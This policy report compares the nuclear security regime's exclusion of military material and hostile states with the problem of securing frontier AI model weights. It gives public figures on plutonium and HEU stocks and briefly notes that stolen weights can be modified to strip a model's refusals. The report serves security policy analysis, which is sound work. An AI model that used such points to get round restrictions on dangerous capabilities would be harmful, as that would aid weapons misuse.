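# Military Material and Hostile States Outside the Nuclear Security Regime, and What That Means for Protecting AI Model Weights

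## What the nuclear security regime protects, and what model weights are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or the facilities that hold it. Governments have built up international agreements on nuclear security since 1980. The standards in those agreements apply to civilian material and address theft by non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act under the lawful authority of a state. They do not cover material in military programmes or theft by one state from another.

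Advanced artificial intelligence poses a similar security problem. The target for theft is a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, and hostile states are probably the most capable of stealing them. Whether governments could protect weights with an agreement based on the nuclear security regime depends a good deal on how closely a stolen file resembles a stolen kilogram of plutonium.

### Weapons-usable material

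Nearly all the material that could be used to make a nuclear explosive is either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, together called weapons-usable material.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more, but any HEU can be made into a weapon with enough material and skill. Enrichment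 is easy to reverse. An operator can dilute HEU with natural uranium until it is ordinary reactor fuel, which a terrorist could not turn into a bomb.

Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it when neutrons strike uranium, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. Chemical extraction is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. That radioactivity also deters thieves, a protection that plutonium loses once it is separated. Plutonium from power reactors has a mix of isotopes that can set a weapon off too early. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it is misleading to treat this plutonium as a lesser worry for that reason, since a bomb that fizzled could still explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, enough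 to kill tens of thousands of people in a city.

The IAEA's working figures for one nuclear device are 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) gives those figures and puts world stocks in 2022 at roughly 1,250 tons of HEU and 550 tons of separated plutonium, in more than 20 countries. By the IAEA's figures, that is enough for more than 100,000 devices.

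No terrorist group could make this material, because the plants are too large and the expertise too specialised. The National Academies accordingly found that acquiring enough HEU is "the most difficult step" in constructing an improvised nuclear device. The Hiroshima bomb used a simple design, known as the gun type, that brought two pieces of HEU together quickly. A plutonium gun would be too likely to go off early, so plutonium requires implosion, the rapid and symmetrical compression of a sphere. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier concluded that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but potentially within the capabilities of a sophisticated group that had obtained the material. They also warned against exaggerating the danger. Whatever the odds of such an attack, a group without the material cannot build a bomb, even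 if it has skilled engineers.

A government with money and time can build its own enrichment plants and reactors, so it doesn't have to steal nuclear material to make a bomb. But *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out in an argument mostly about terrorists that stolen material could save a state years of work on its first bomb.

### Security, safeguards and safety

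Newcomers tend to confuse nuclear security with safeguards and safety. Suppose that eight kilograms of plutonium go missing from a civilian storeroom. If an employee stole the plutonium to sell it, security has failed. If the government secretly moved it to a weapons laboratory, the guards may have done their job, and detecting the move is the task of safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a state itself diverts civilian material to weapons. If faulty equipment had instead set the plutonium on fire, that would be a matter of nuclear safety. *Background information* (Jalouneix, 2017), drawing on IAEA glossaries, describes safety as the measures taken to prevent accidents or limit their effects.

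Safety, security and safeguards overlap in practice. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023) gives safety and security the same ultimate aim, protecting people, property and the environment from radiation. A good inventory helps both a safeguards inspector and a site manager who suspects an insider.

However, the law treats safeguards and security differently. Through safeguards, the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. It does this under agreements that states have signed, chiefly in connection with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments regard security, meaning protection against theft, as a sovereign matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the IAEA has no legal authority over national protection programmes, although it helps when a state asks.

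### The agreements on nuclear security

The oldest part of the regime is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the Physical Protection Convention), which opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in 1987. It obliges parties to guard civilian nuclear material to agreed levels during international transport, make its theft a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

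After the attacks of 11 September 2001, concern about large-scale terrorism led governments to revise the convention, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. The amendment of July 2005 also required parties to protect civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to protect civilian facilities, including against sabotage. It took effect only in May 2016, because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it first.

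Also in 2005, governments adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism. It requires parties to punish anyone who unlawfully possesses radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, injure or cause substantial damage, and sets out what those governments should do with material they seize.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state, including those that have joined neither treaty, to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials out of the hands of non-state actors.

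Governments turn to the IAEA's guidance for practical detail. The agency's Nuclear Security Series of consensus documents includes physical protection recommendations known to specialists as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues (2016) explain in *Improving the security of all nuclear materials* that these recommendations describe how states should secure civilian material. A state may also apply them to other material.

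At the four Nuclear Security Summits, held in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, presidents and prime ministers made mostly voluntary promises on behalf of their own countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts more than 260 national commitments and reports the removal of highly enriched uranium and plutonium equivalent to 150 nuclear weapons. The leaders ended the series in 2016 and handed its action plans to standing bodies such as the UN and the IAEA.

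These arrangements cannot compel a careless government to improve. The amended Physical Protection Convention lists twelve principles, including defence in depth (several layers that an intruder must overcome) and protection based on the current threat, but under the first principle, responsibility for protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". Ahead of the last summit, Lugar and Bieniawski, in *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, presented the findings of a study group of former officials from six nuclear-armed countries. The group's chairs complained that no mechanism existed for holding countries accountable for lax security.

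### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the billions of numbers in that function that determine its output for any given input. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a vast body of text and other data until the model performs well. The finished weights contain what the model has learned.

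The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Training requires large amounts of data, specialised chips running for long periods, and researchers who know how to use them. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model was cheap by comparison, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. To use a model, someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run it and its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. A capable thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

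So far the comparison with weapons-usable material holds up well. Producing either takes an industrial plant and scarce expertise, and theft lets a group skip that step. But a group that steals HEU still has to build a bomb around it, while stolen weights are much closer to a finished product.

A thief who steals the weights can also use the model without the developer intervening. When a company keeps its weights to itself, customers send their requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. AI developers call these measures safeguards, but this report calls them restrictions to avoid confusion with nuclear inspections, which are also called safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found people using its Claude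 models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because the models ran on a system it oversaw.

Someone who has a model's weights on their own machine can run it unobserved and alter the weights until the model stops refusing requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in models with public weights can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose and which more than 70 companies defended in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them. But a thief who had taken a closed model would technically be in the same position as a user who had downloaded an open one.

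How much that matters depends on what the restrictions were preventing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional restrictions because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that the models would help, but the companies took the possibility seriously enough to act on it. A thief would have those models without the additional restrictions.

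### Stealing a file

Stealing plutonium leaves its owner with less of it, so a careful inventory should reveal the theft. Thieves steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place and still in use by customers. Unless somebody noticed the copying itself, the developer may not learn of the theft.

Recovery is also less useful for weights than for nuclear material. The Physical Protection Convention obliges parties to help one another find and return stolen material, and getting it back deprives the thief of it. But a thief who returns a file may have kept copies. There is no equivalent of diluting HEU, because no one can degrade a copy on somebody else's disk. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French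 company Mistral in 2024.

Some physical properties of model weights help the defender. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Nobody can memorise them, whereas an engineer can remember the architecture, which is a far smaller secret and known to many more people. Most employees do not need to read the full weights file, so a company can give them ways of using the model that do not let them copy it.

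Commercial use, however, makes model weights harder to isolate than plutonium. A state can leave plutonium in a vault for decades, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights loaded on machines that customers can reach over the internet.

### The question for an agreement on weights

Countries have advanced nuclear security cooperation through agreements with two large omissions. The agreed standards don't cover military material, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate makes up about four-fifths of all weapons-usable material. The agreements also address threats only from individuals and groups, not from hostile states.

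Leaving military material and hostile states out of the nuclear security regime weakens it. Terrorists will not care whether their plutonium is labeled civilian or military, as the study group behind Lugar and Bieniawski's report observed, and will go wherever protection is weakest. Protecting the remaining material is still worthwhile, because terrorists can build a nuclear bomb only with material that a state has made, so each well-guarded civilian store removes one opportunity. Safeguards also exist to check on many of the states that might make their own bombs, so hostile states left out of security agreements are not ignored altogether.

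This reasoning probably does not carry over to weights. AI companies already expect states to try to steal from them. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has warned its staff about approaches by state-sponsored actors, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. A state that stole eight kilograms of plutonium would have only that amount, but one that copied a set of weights would have the entire model and could reproduce it at will. Its copy might also leak to the criminals and terrorists whom the agreement was meant to stop.

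An agreement limited to those criminals and terrorists might nonetheless be the only kind rival governments would sign, and it could still prevent the easier thefts. The open question is whether an agreement on weights would protect too little if it had the same omissions that made nuclear cooperation possible.

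## How the agreements exclude military material, and how much they leave out

Military material falls outside the nuclear security regime mainly because of a few lines in the Physical Protection Convention, the one treaty in the regime with detailed rules on guarding nuclear material. Several other agreements cover military material, but none specifies how well a state must guard it.

### The Physical Protection Convention

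The *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 1979) defines nuclear material without regard to its purpose, so the plutonium in a warhead meets the definition just as the plutonium in a civilian store does. But Article 2 limits the convention to material "used for peaceful purposes".

Even for civilian material, the original convention set levels of protection only for international shipments, not for material at home, although its duties on theft and recovery covered both.

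Military material appears only in the preamble, which explains the treaty's aims and does not normally create duties. There the parties recognise that military material needs effective protection, and record their understanding that it "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection". They did not agree on any way to verify this.

The whole convention applies only to civilian material, so the limit covers its duties to prosecute or extradite thieves and to help recover what they took, as well as its rules on guarding. A government that caught someone with plutonium from a foreign weapons plant would have no obligation under this treaty to prosecute the thief or return the plutonium.

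In 2005, governments extended the convention to domestic material and facilities and made its military exclusion explicit. The new Article 2(5) excludes any material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility containing it (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005). The word "retained" extends the exclusion to stocks that a state is keeping for military use but not currently using, such as plutonium that no current warhead needs.

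The parties also rewrote the preamble. In 1980 they had recognised the importance of protecting military material. The amended preamble describes this as a responsibility of the state that possesses the material, and repeats the assurance that the protection is and will remain stringent.

The reference to facilities matters because many sites handle both civilian and military material. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes components for American warheads and also supplies HEU to research reactors in the United States and Europe. Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses fuel from civilian power stations and stores material from dismantled weapons. On a plain reading of Article 2(5), the convention still covers civilian material in a building that also holds military material, but it does not cover the building itself.

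### Agreements that cover military material without a standard

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is broader. It requires every state to have effective physical protection for all its nuclear material, including the material in weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* (2015). But the resolution gives no specific guidelines on what counts as effective, so two governments with very different fences, guards and inventories could both claim to comply.

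The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism also does not distinguish between civilian and military material. It defines radioactive material by its physical properties, and its definition of a nuclear facility includes the reactors that propel ships. Unlawfully obtaining warhead plutonium in order to kill people would therefore be an offence under it. Article 4 exempts certain activities of armed forces, but it does not exclude military material from the convention. The convention is much weaker on prevention. Article 8 asks parties to make every effort to adopt appropriate measures to protect radioactive material, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account, but lets them choose the measures.

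Those recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, come closest to an international standard. Under paragraph 1.18, states "may decide whether or not to extend the publication's use to other purposes", which can include protecting military material. There is no technical obstacle to this, because the recommended level of protection depends on the type of material, its quantity and how radioactive it is. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that the strictest level applies to more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of HEU, if the material is unirradiated, meaning it has not been in a reactor. A weapons laboratory could use the same thresholds as a civilian fuel plant, but it has no international obligation to do so.

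National leaders have used the widest language. In their communiqué from the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, leaders from more than 50 countries reaffirmed that states must keep all nuclear material secure, "including nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Military Materials Security Study Group* points out that the leaders made no concrete recommendations for securing that material better. A fact sheet from the same summit, quoted in The Intercept's *Obama’s Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World’s Bomb-Ready Uranium*, said that material in weapons was not excluded from discussion but that "the emphasis is on nuclear materials in industry".

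According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, the communiqués of all four summits referred to "all" nuclear material, but the specific promises, including "gift baskets" (joint pledges by groups of countries), were largely confined to civilian material. They found the same pattern at the IAEA, where member states have mentioned material in weapons programmes in their annual resolutions since 2013, but the detailed guidance still covers only civilian material. Governments have thus accepted in general terms that they must secure military material, but they have not accepted any common measure of whether they are doing so.

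### How much material this leaves out

The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines military material as HEU and separated plutonium outside civilian nuclear programmes. Using estimates by Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst in Geneva, it put world stocks at 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2014. Of these stocks, 1,330 tonnes of HEU and 226 tonnes of plutonium were outside civilian programmes.

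That is 97 percent of the HEU and 45 percent of the plutonium. Added together, 1,556 of 1,873 tonnes were military, or 83 percent.

The two materials differ so much because civilian industry uses them differently. Ordinary power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, so civilian demand for HEU is small and comes mostly from research reactors and medical isotope production. But some countries have separated large amounts of plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel. Britain alone owns 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The panel is an independent group of nuclear experts, and most writers on the subject use its estimates.

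### What counts as military material

Active warheads contained only about 13 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, and less than a sixth of all military material. Because most military material is outside active warheads, Fitzpatrick and colleagues prefer the term "non-civilian."

The table below uses their shares, which come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2015 report. The tonnages are those shares multiplied by the 2014 total. The last column summarises the same report's account of who holds each kind of material in the United States. Other countries may divide custody differently.

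| Kind of military material | Share of all weapons-usable material | Approximate tonnes | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warheads | 13% | 240 | Mostly the Defense Department; the Energy Department during transport and maintenance |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 8% | 150 | Both departments |
| Reserves for naval fuel | 13% | 240 | Civilian contractors at government-owned sites |
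| Declared excess to military needs, awaiting disposal | 9% | 170 | Civilian contractors at Energy Department sites |
| Other non-civilian uses, including bulk storage | 37% | 690 | Civilian contractors at Energy Department sites |

These shares add up to 80 percent, not 83. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also list material in naval reactors and military research reactors but give no share for it. That material, and perhaps rounding, may account for the missing 3 percentage points.

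Bulk storage and other uses make up by far the largest category of military material, and in the United States civilian contractors look after it. So much of the material the convention excludes as military is in warehouses and processing plants similar to the civilian sites it covers. Deployed warheads raise special problems of secrecy, but they are a small part of the excluded material.

Naval fuel is a special case because it is military without being part of a weapon. American submarines and aircraft carriers run on uranium enriched to 93 or 97 percent, which is as usable in a bomb as the uranium in a warhead. Much of it came from the weapons programme. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material* report of 2013 records that the United States set aside 152 tonnes of excess weapons HEU for naval fuel. According to the panel's *Countries* pages, about 85 tonnes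 remained in the American reserve at the start of 2025, and Russia has declared no naval reserve.

### Who decides what is military

The Physical Protection Convention does not define "military purposes" or provide a procedure for settling doubtful cases. In practice, the state that owns the material decides whether it counts as military, and it can change that decision.

The line between peaceful and military material can be unclear for plutonium that a government has declared excess. The convention covers material "used for peaceful purposes" and excludes material "used or retained for military purposes". Neither description fits old warhead components well when a government has promised never to use them again but has not yet destroyed them or turned them into fuel. The United States reports 49.4 tonnes of excess plutonium to the IAEA alongside other countries' civilian stocks, even though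 most of it is still in weapons, weapon components or other forms with classified features.

Several governments have recently moved material between the military and civilian categories or given themselves the option, although these decisions don't change how useful the plutonium would be to a thief. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the United States cancelled a programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium, which leaves the status of 25 tonnes uncertain. France has said it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it released when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

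An exclusion for military model weights would be even harder to apply, because a defence ministry and a company's customers can use copies of the same model at the same time, whereas a kilogram of plutonium can belong to only one programme at a time. If an agreement exempted the ministry's copy, a thief could steal the company's model from the ministry.

### Current stocks

The newest estimates, for the start of 2025, are 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. The panel prepared them for an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

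The panel sorts material by whether it is available for weapons, not by whether it is civilian, so its categories must be regrouped to compare these figures with the 2014 ones. The military total must include everything in weapons or available for them, plus naval fuel, uranium awaiting dilution, and plutonium that the United States and Russia made for weapons but agreed not to use in them. That total is about 1,210 tonnes of HEU and 230 tonnes of plutonium.

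| | End of 2014 (tonnes) | Start of 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| All HEU | 1,366 | 1,240 |
| Military HEU | 1,330 (97%) | about 1,210 (98%) |
| All separated plutonium | 507 | 565 |
| Military plutonium | 226 (45%) | about 230 (41%) |
| Both materials | 1,873 | 1,805 |
| Military share of both | 1,556 (83%) | about 1,440 (80%) |

This calculation treats about 20 tonnes of American and Russian HEU for research reactors as civilian. Some of the Russian HEU is in military-related facilities, but counting all 20 tonnes as military would raise the overall military share by only one percentage point.

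The military share has therefore fallen slightly since 2014 because stocks of military uranium shrank and civilian plutonium grew by more than 50 tonnes, not because governments agreed to protect more material. Some of the fall in uranium may reflect a difference in counting, since the current tables leave out material that has been in a reactor. The totals now change slowly, and *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, 2025) gave the same two world totals for a year earlier.

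Russia and the United States hold more than nine-tenths of the HEU and plutonium that is in weapons or available for them. Seven other states have nuclear weapons, but their stocks are small by comparison, although India, Pakistan and probably Israel are still producing material for military use. Better protection in Russia and the United States would therefore cover most of the material the agreements exclude.

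### Why published figures differ

Other published percentages for the military share differ, but most are compatible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative used 85 percent before it published the 83 percent figure. The earlier number came from a 2012 paper, updated in 2014, which assumed a world stock of about 2,000 tonnes. That implies about 1,700 tonnes of military material, compared with 1,556 tonnes in the later count, while the civilian amount is nearly the same in both. Some of the difference is probably real, because Russia and the United States were diluting surplus weapons uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that almost 650 tonnes of military HEU had been diluted by the end of 2014. But the later count also had an uncertainty of 140 tonnes in either direction, about as large as the gap between the two military totals.

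The highest figure given for the military share is 97 to 98 percent, which The Intercept attributed to the US Department of Energy. It is accurate for uranium alone but would be far too high for all weapons-usable material, because more than half of the world's separated plutonium is civilian.

Counting only the material in weapons or available for them gives a lower figure of 69 percent, or 1,240 of 1,805 tonnes at the start of 2025. This count leaves out the American naval reserve and the surplus plutonium in old weapon components, so it is useful for estimating how many weapons states could build but understates how much the security agreements omit.

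A third possible measure is the share of material under international inspection. Only about 170 tonnes of HEU and plutonium, or 9 percent of the total, are under safeguards or other outside monitoring. Much of the civilian material in nuclear-armed states is not, including all 116.8 tonnes of Britain's civilian plutonium. The Physical Protection Convention still covers that plutonium because it applies to material in peaceful use, whether or not the material is inspected.

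Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from Russia, which has never declared how much HEU it produced. The panel estimates that Russia has 672 tonnes in or available for weapons, but the figure could be off by 120 tonnes in either direction. That is more than the combined HEU of every country except Russia and the United States. Even an error that large would change the military share of the world total by less than two percentage points.

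## How the agreements leave out hostile states, and what states have stolen

Article 2(5) of the amended Physical Protection Convention explicitly excludes military material. The agreements leave out hostile states less directly, through definitions, a clause on armed forces, and regulators' judgement that guards at a nuclear plant cannot be expected to fight an army.

### Thieves who work for a government

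A footnote to the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-State actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities the resolution covers. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* describes this as a broader concept than "terrorist". The definition covers a smuggler with no political aims and a company that sells centrifuge parts on the side. It probably doesn't cover an intelligence officer who steals on orders, because he acts under the authority of a state, even if it isn't the state he is stealing from. The resolution doesn't define "lawful" authority.

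The definition matters most in the resolution's first two paragraphs, which forbid states to support non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction and require laws against what those actors do. The third paragraph requires states to account for material and protect it physically, with the stated aim of preventing proliferation. It doesn't specify any kind of thief, so a government may protect its plutonium against foreign commandos but isn't required to plan for them. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, described how the text evolved from a counter-proliferation initiative into a more focused code of conduct that the Council's five permanent members could accept.

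Whether a thief counts as a non-state actor can depend on what a government admits. In February 2004, nearly three months before the Council adopted the resolution, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. He had run one of Pakistan's main weapons laboratories, but the government said he had acted without its authority. He was a non-state actor if that was true but not if his superiors had approved the sales, though the buyers would have received the same equipment in either case.

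The Physical Protection Convention treats theft as a crime committed by individuals. Article 7 of the amended text, in the version published by the Centre for International Law, requires each party to criminalise acts such as theft, robbery, embezzlement and sabotage. The list includes organising or directing a theft, so on its face it could apply to a government officer who recruits a thief. Under Article 11A, a party cannot refuse extradition solely because the offence was political. But the officer would usually be at home, protected by the government that sent him.

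Article 2(4)(b), the armed forces clause, excludes two kinds of military activity from the convention. The first is what armed forces do during an armed conflict, which international humanitarian law (the law of war) governs. The second is the official activities of a state's military forces at other times, to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. Under the next two subparagraphs, the convention does not authorise the use of force against peaceful nuclear material or facilities, and does not make otherwise unlawful acts lawful.

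The clause does not mention civilian intelligence services. If their agents stole plutonium from a foreign civilian store in peacetime, the ordinary offence of theft in Article 7 would seem to apply. The convention therefore does not seem to exclude all theft by states. But it creates no offence that a state itself can commit, and it offers the victim little help if the thief's government denies everything.

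It also leaves each government free to decide which attackers to prepare for. Parties must protect material against theft by anyone, and under one of the convention's principles they should base that protection on "the State's current evaluation of the threat". A government that fears an attack by its neighbour can plan for one. Whether a nuclear site has any defence against a hostile state therefore depends mostly on national rules.

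### How a regulator chooses the attackers

The main national rule is the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. It might specify the number of attackers, their weapons and tools, and whether an employee is helping them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, notes that setting it is normally a national responsibility.

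Under the IAEA (2021) guide to design basis threats, government agencies pool what they know about possible attackers, including intelligence, police reports and records of past incidents. They screen out attackers who lack the ability or the intention to cause unacceptable harm. They group the rest into types, adjust the descriptions for policy reasons such as cost or uncertainty, and tailor them to particular sites. The regulator gives the result to the operator, who works out how such attackers might proceed and designs protection to stop them.

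The guide advises caution about dropping attackers from the list. Officials should not drop an attacker because the existing guards could stop him, since the operator might later remove those guards if the design basis threat no longer required them. They should also hesitate to drop a highly capable attacker who merely seems to lack a motive. But the guide accepts that weighing costs against benefits may reduce the capabilities that officials assume attackers have.

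The upper limit of the design basis threat matters most for hostile states. The IAEA tells each state to choose a level of attacker capability above which the state, rather than the operator, is mainly responsible for responding. The design basis threat describes only attackers below that level. Above it, the operator may still help to resist the attack or limit the damage, and the state should have a contingency plan that coordinates its response with the operator's.

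This threshold separates attackers by capability, regardless of whom they work for. The guide gives terrorists, other criminals and extremists as examples of potential adversaries, but doesn't limit the list to them. It also asks officials to consider attacks from a distance with drones or missiles, and adversaries who plan attacks in several stages over long periods. Some of those capabilities are more typical of states than of criminals. Hostile states are mostly above the threshold because of their capabilities. The guide leaves governments to deal with those states and sets no standard for how well governments must do it.

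### The American rule on enemies of the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), or 10 CFR 50.13, exempts applicants for a licence to build and run a reactor from having to protect specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule also covers certain other nuclear plants. A parallel rule, the Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts*, extends the exemption to newer kinds of licence and to approvals of standard reactor designs.

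According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), officials issued the rule in 1967 amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear power plants in Florida. They mainly wanted to make clear that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. A power company could not reasonably buy anti-aircraft missiles, and few people would have wanted it to.

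The wording of 50.13 covers attacks and "destructive acts, including sabotage", but does not mention theft. An owner can cite the rule to explain why a reactor has no defence against bombers, but it would be a weak justification for failing to stop a foreign agent from stealing plutonium. Using the rule as a precedent for leaving state thieves out of an agreement extends it beyond what it says.

Theft comes under the design basis threat, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Commission set one threat for sabotage, which applies to power reactors and some fuel plants, and another for theft, which applies to plants holding the largest quantities of weapons-usable material. The 2007 rule requires those sites to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, may arrive in several groups through different entrances, and may have help from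 inside. It also added cyberattacks and bombs carried by boat. More specific details, including particular weapons, are not public.

The commission received 919 comments on its proposal. Some objected that the proposal did not require plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who carried out the September 11 hijackings. The commission disagreed, noting among other things that official reports differed on whether this had been one attack or four. Others asked what the commission meant by limiting the threat to one "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". They suspected the real limit was cost.

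The commission denied this. By law, it may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate, though it may when choosing how to meet that level. It said the limit reflected what private guards may lawfully carry, which is generally what civilians can buy. Congress had recently allowed the commission to authorise better weapons, but the most powerful would remain with the military and the police. The commission thought it unreasonable to require guards to defeat attackers whom only those weapons could stop.

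This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it starts from what the defenders can do and works back to the attackers. A regulator who starts from the harm would ask what it takes to keep a bomb's worth of uranium out of the wrong hands, and then find someone who can do it. Several commenters argued similarly that if private guards could not stop an attack from the air, the government should take over the plants' defence. The commission replied that it had no power to federalise the guards or deploy troops, and that soldiers on site would divide command of the plant in an emergency.

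Commenters also asked whether a group like al-Qaeda counted as an enemy of the United States, which would put it under 50.13. The commission said that being beyond the design basis threat and being an enemy of the state "are not equivalent concepts". The design basis threat does not depend on an attacker's identity, sponsorship or nationality. On that reasoning, a plant must be able to defeat a few armed burglars even if a foreign government sent them, but it need not be able to defeat a terrorist group with a fighter jet.

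Both the industry and its critics asked for a clear line between the owner's responsibility and the government's. The commission refused, saying that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to resist an attack of any size, though gradually less effectively as attacks grew larger, while police and federal agencies gave whatever help they could. This may well be the best way to handle a rare emergency, but it means an outsider cannot tell who is responsible for stopping a particular kind of attacker.

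The United States alone decides its nuclear security rules, and it is now changing them again. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June, would replace some detailed requirements with goals that owners could meet in their own way. The commission estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all for the industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 11 January 2027 as the publication date for the final rule.

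### When armies attack nuclear sites

In March 2022, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Fighting during the assault set fire to a training building. No design basis threat for a power plant could have covered an invading army, and the armed forces clause left the seizure to the law of war.

Article 56 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, restricts attacks on nuclear power stations if the attacks could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It allows exceptions and provides for no inspectors.

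The IAEA had inspectors but no power to give orders to an army. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, published seven conditions for keeping a plant safe and secure in wartime, including reliable power from outside and staff who can work without undue pressure. In September 2022 he led a mission across the front line and left a small team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In May 2023 he put five principles to the UN Security Council, including that nobody should attack the plant, fire from it or use it as a base for heavy weapons. The IAEA's board passed resolutions calling on Russia to leave.

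Russia stayed in control of the plant. The IAEA team there, which worked for neither side, reported explosions, drones and damaged power lines, although it sometimes waited a long time for access to parts of the site. When the plant lost all outside power for about a month in September and October 2025, the IAEA helped to arrange local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines. The IAEA's work went well beyond what the convention required of anyone, but it depended on the consent of the army in control.

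In Iran, the attackers targeted facilities for enriching and processing uranium. Israel began striking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is already highly enriched and would be enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further.

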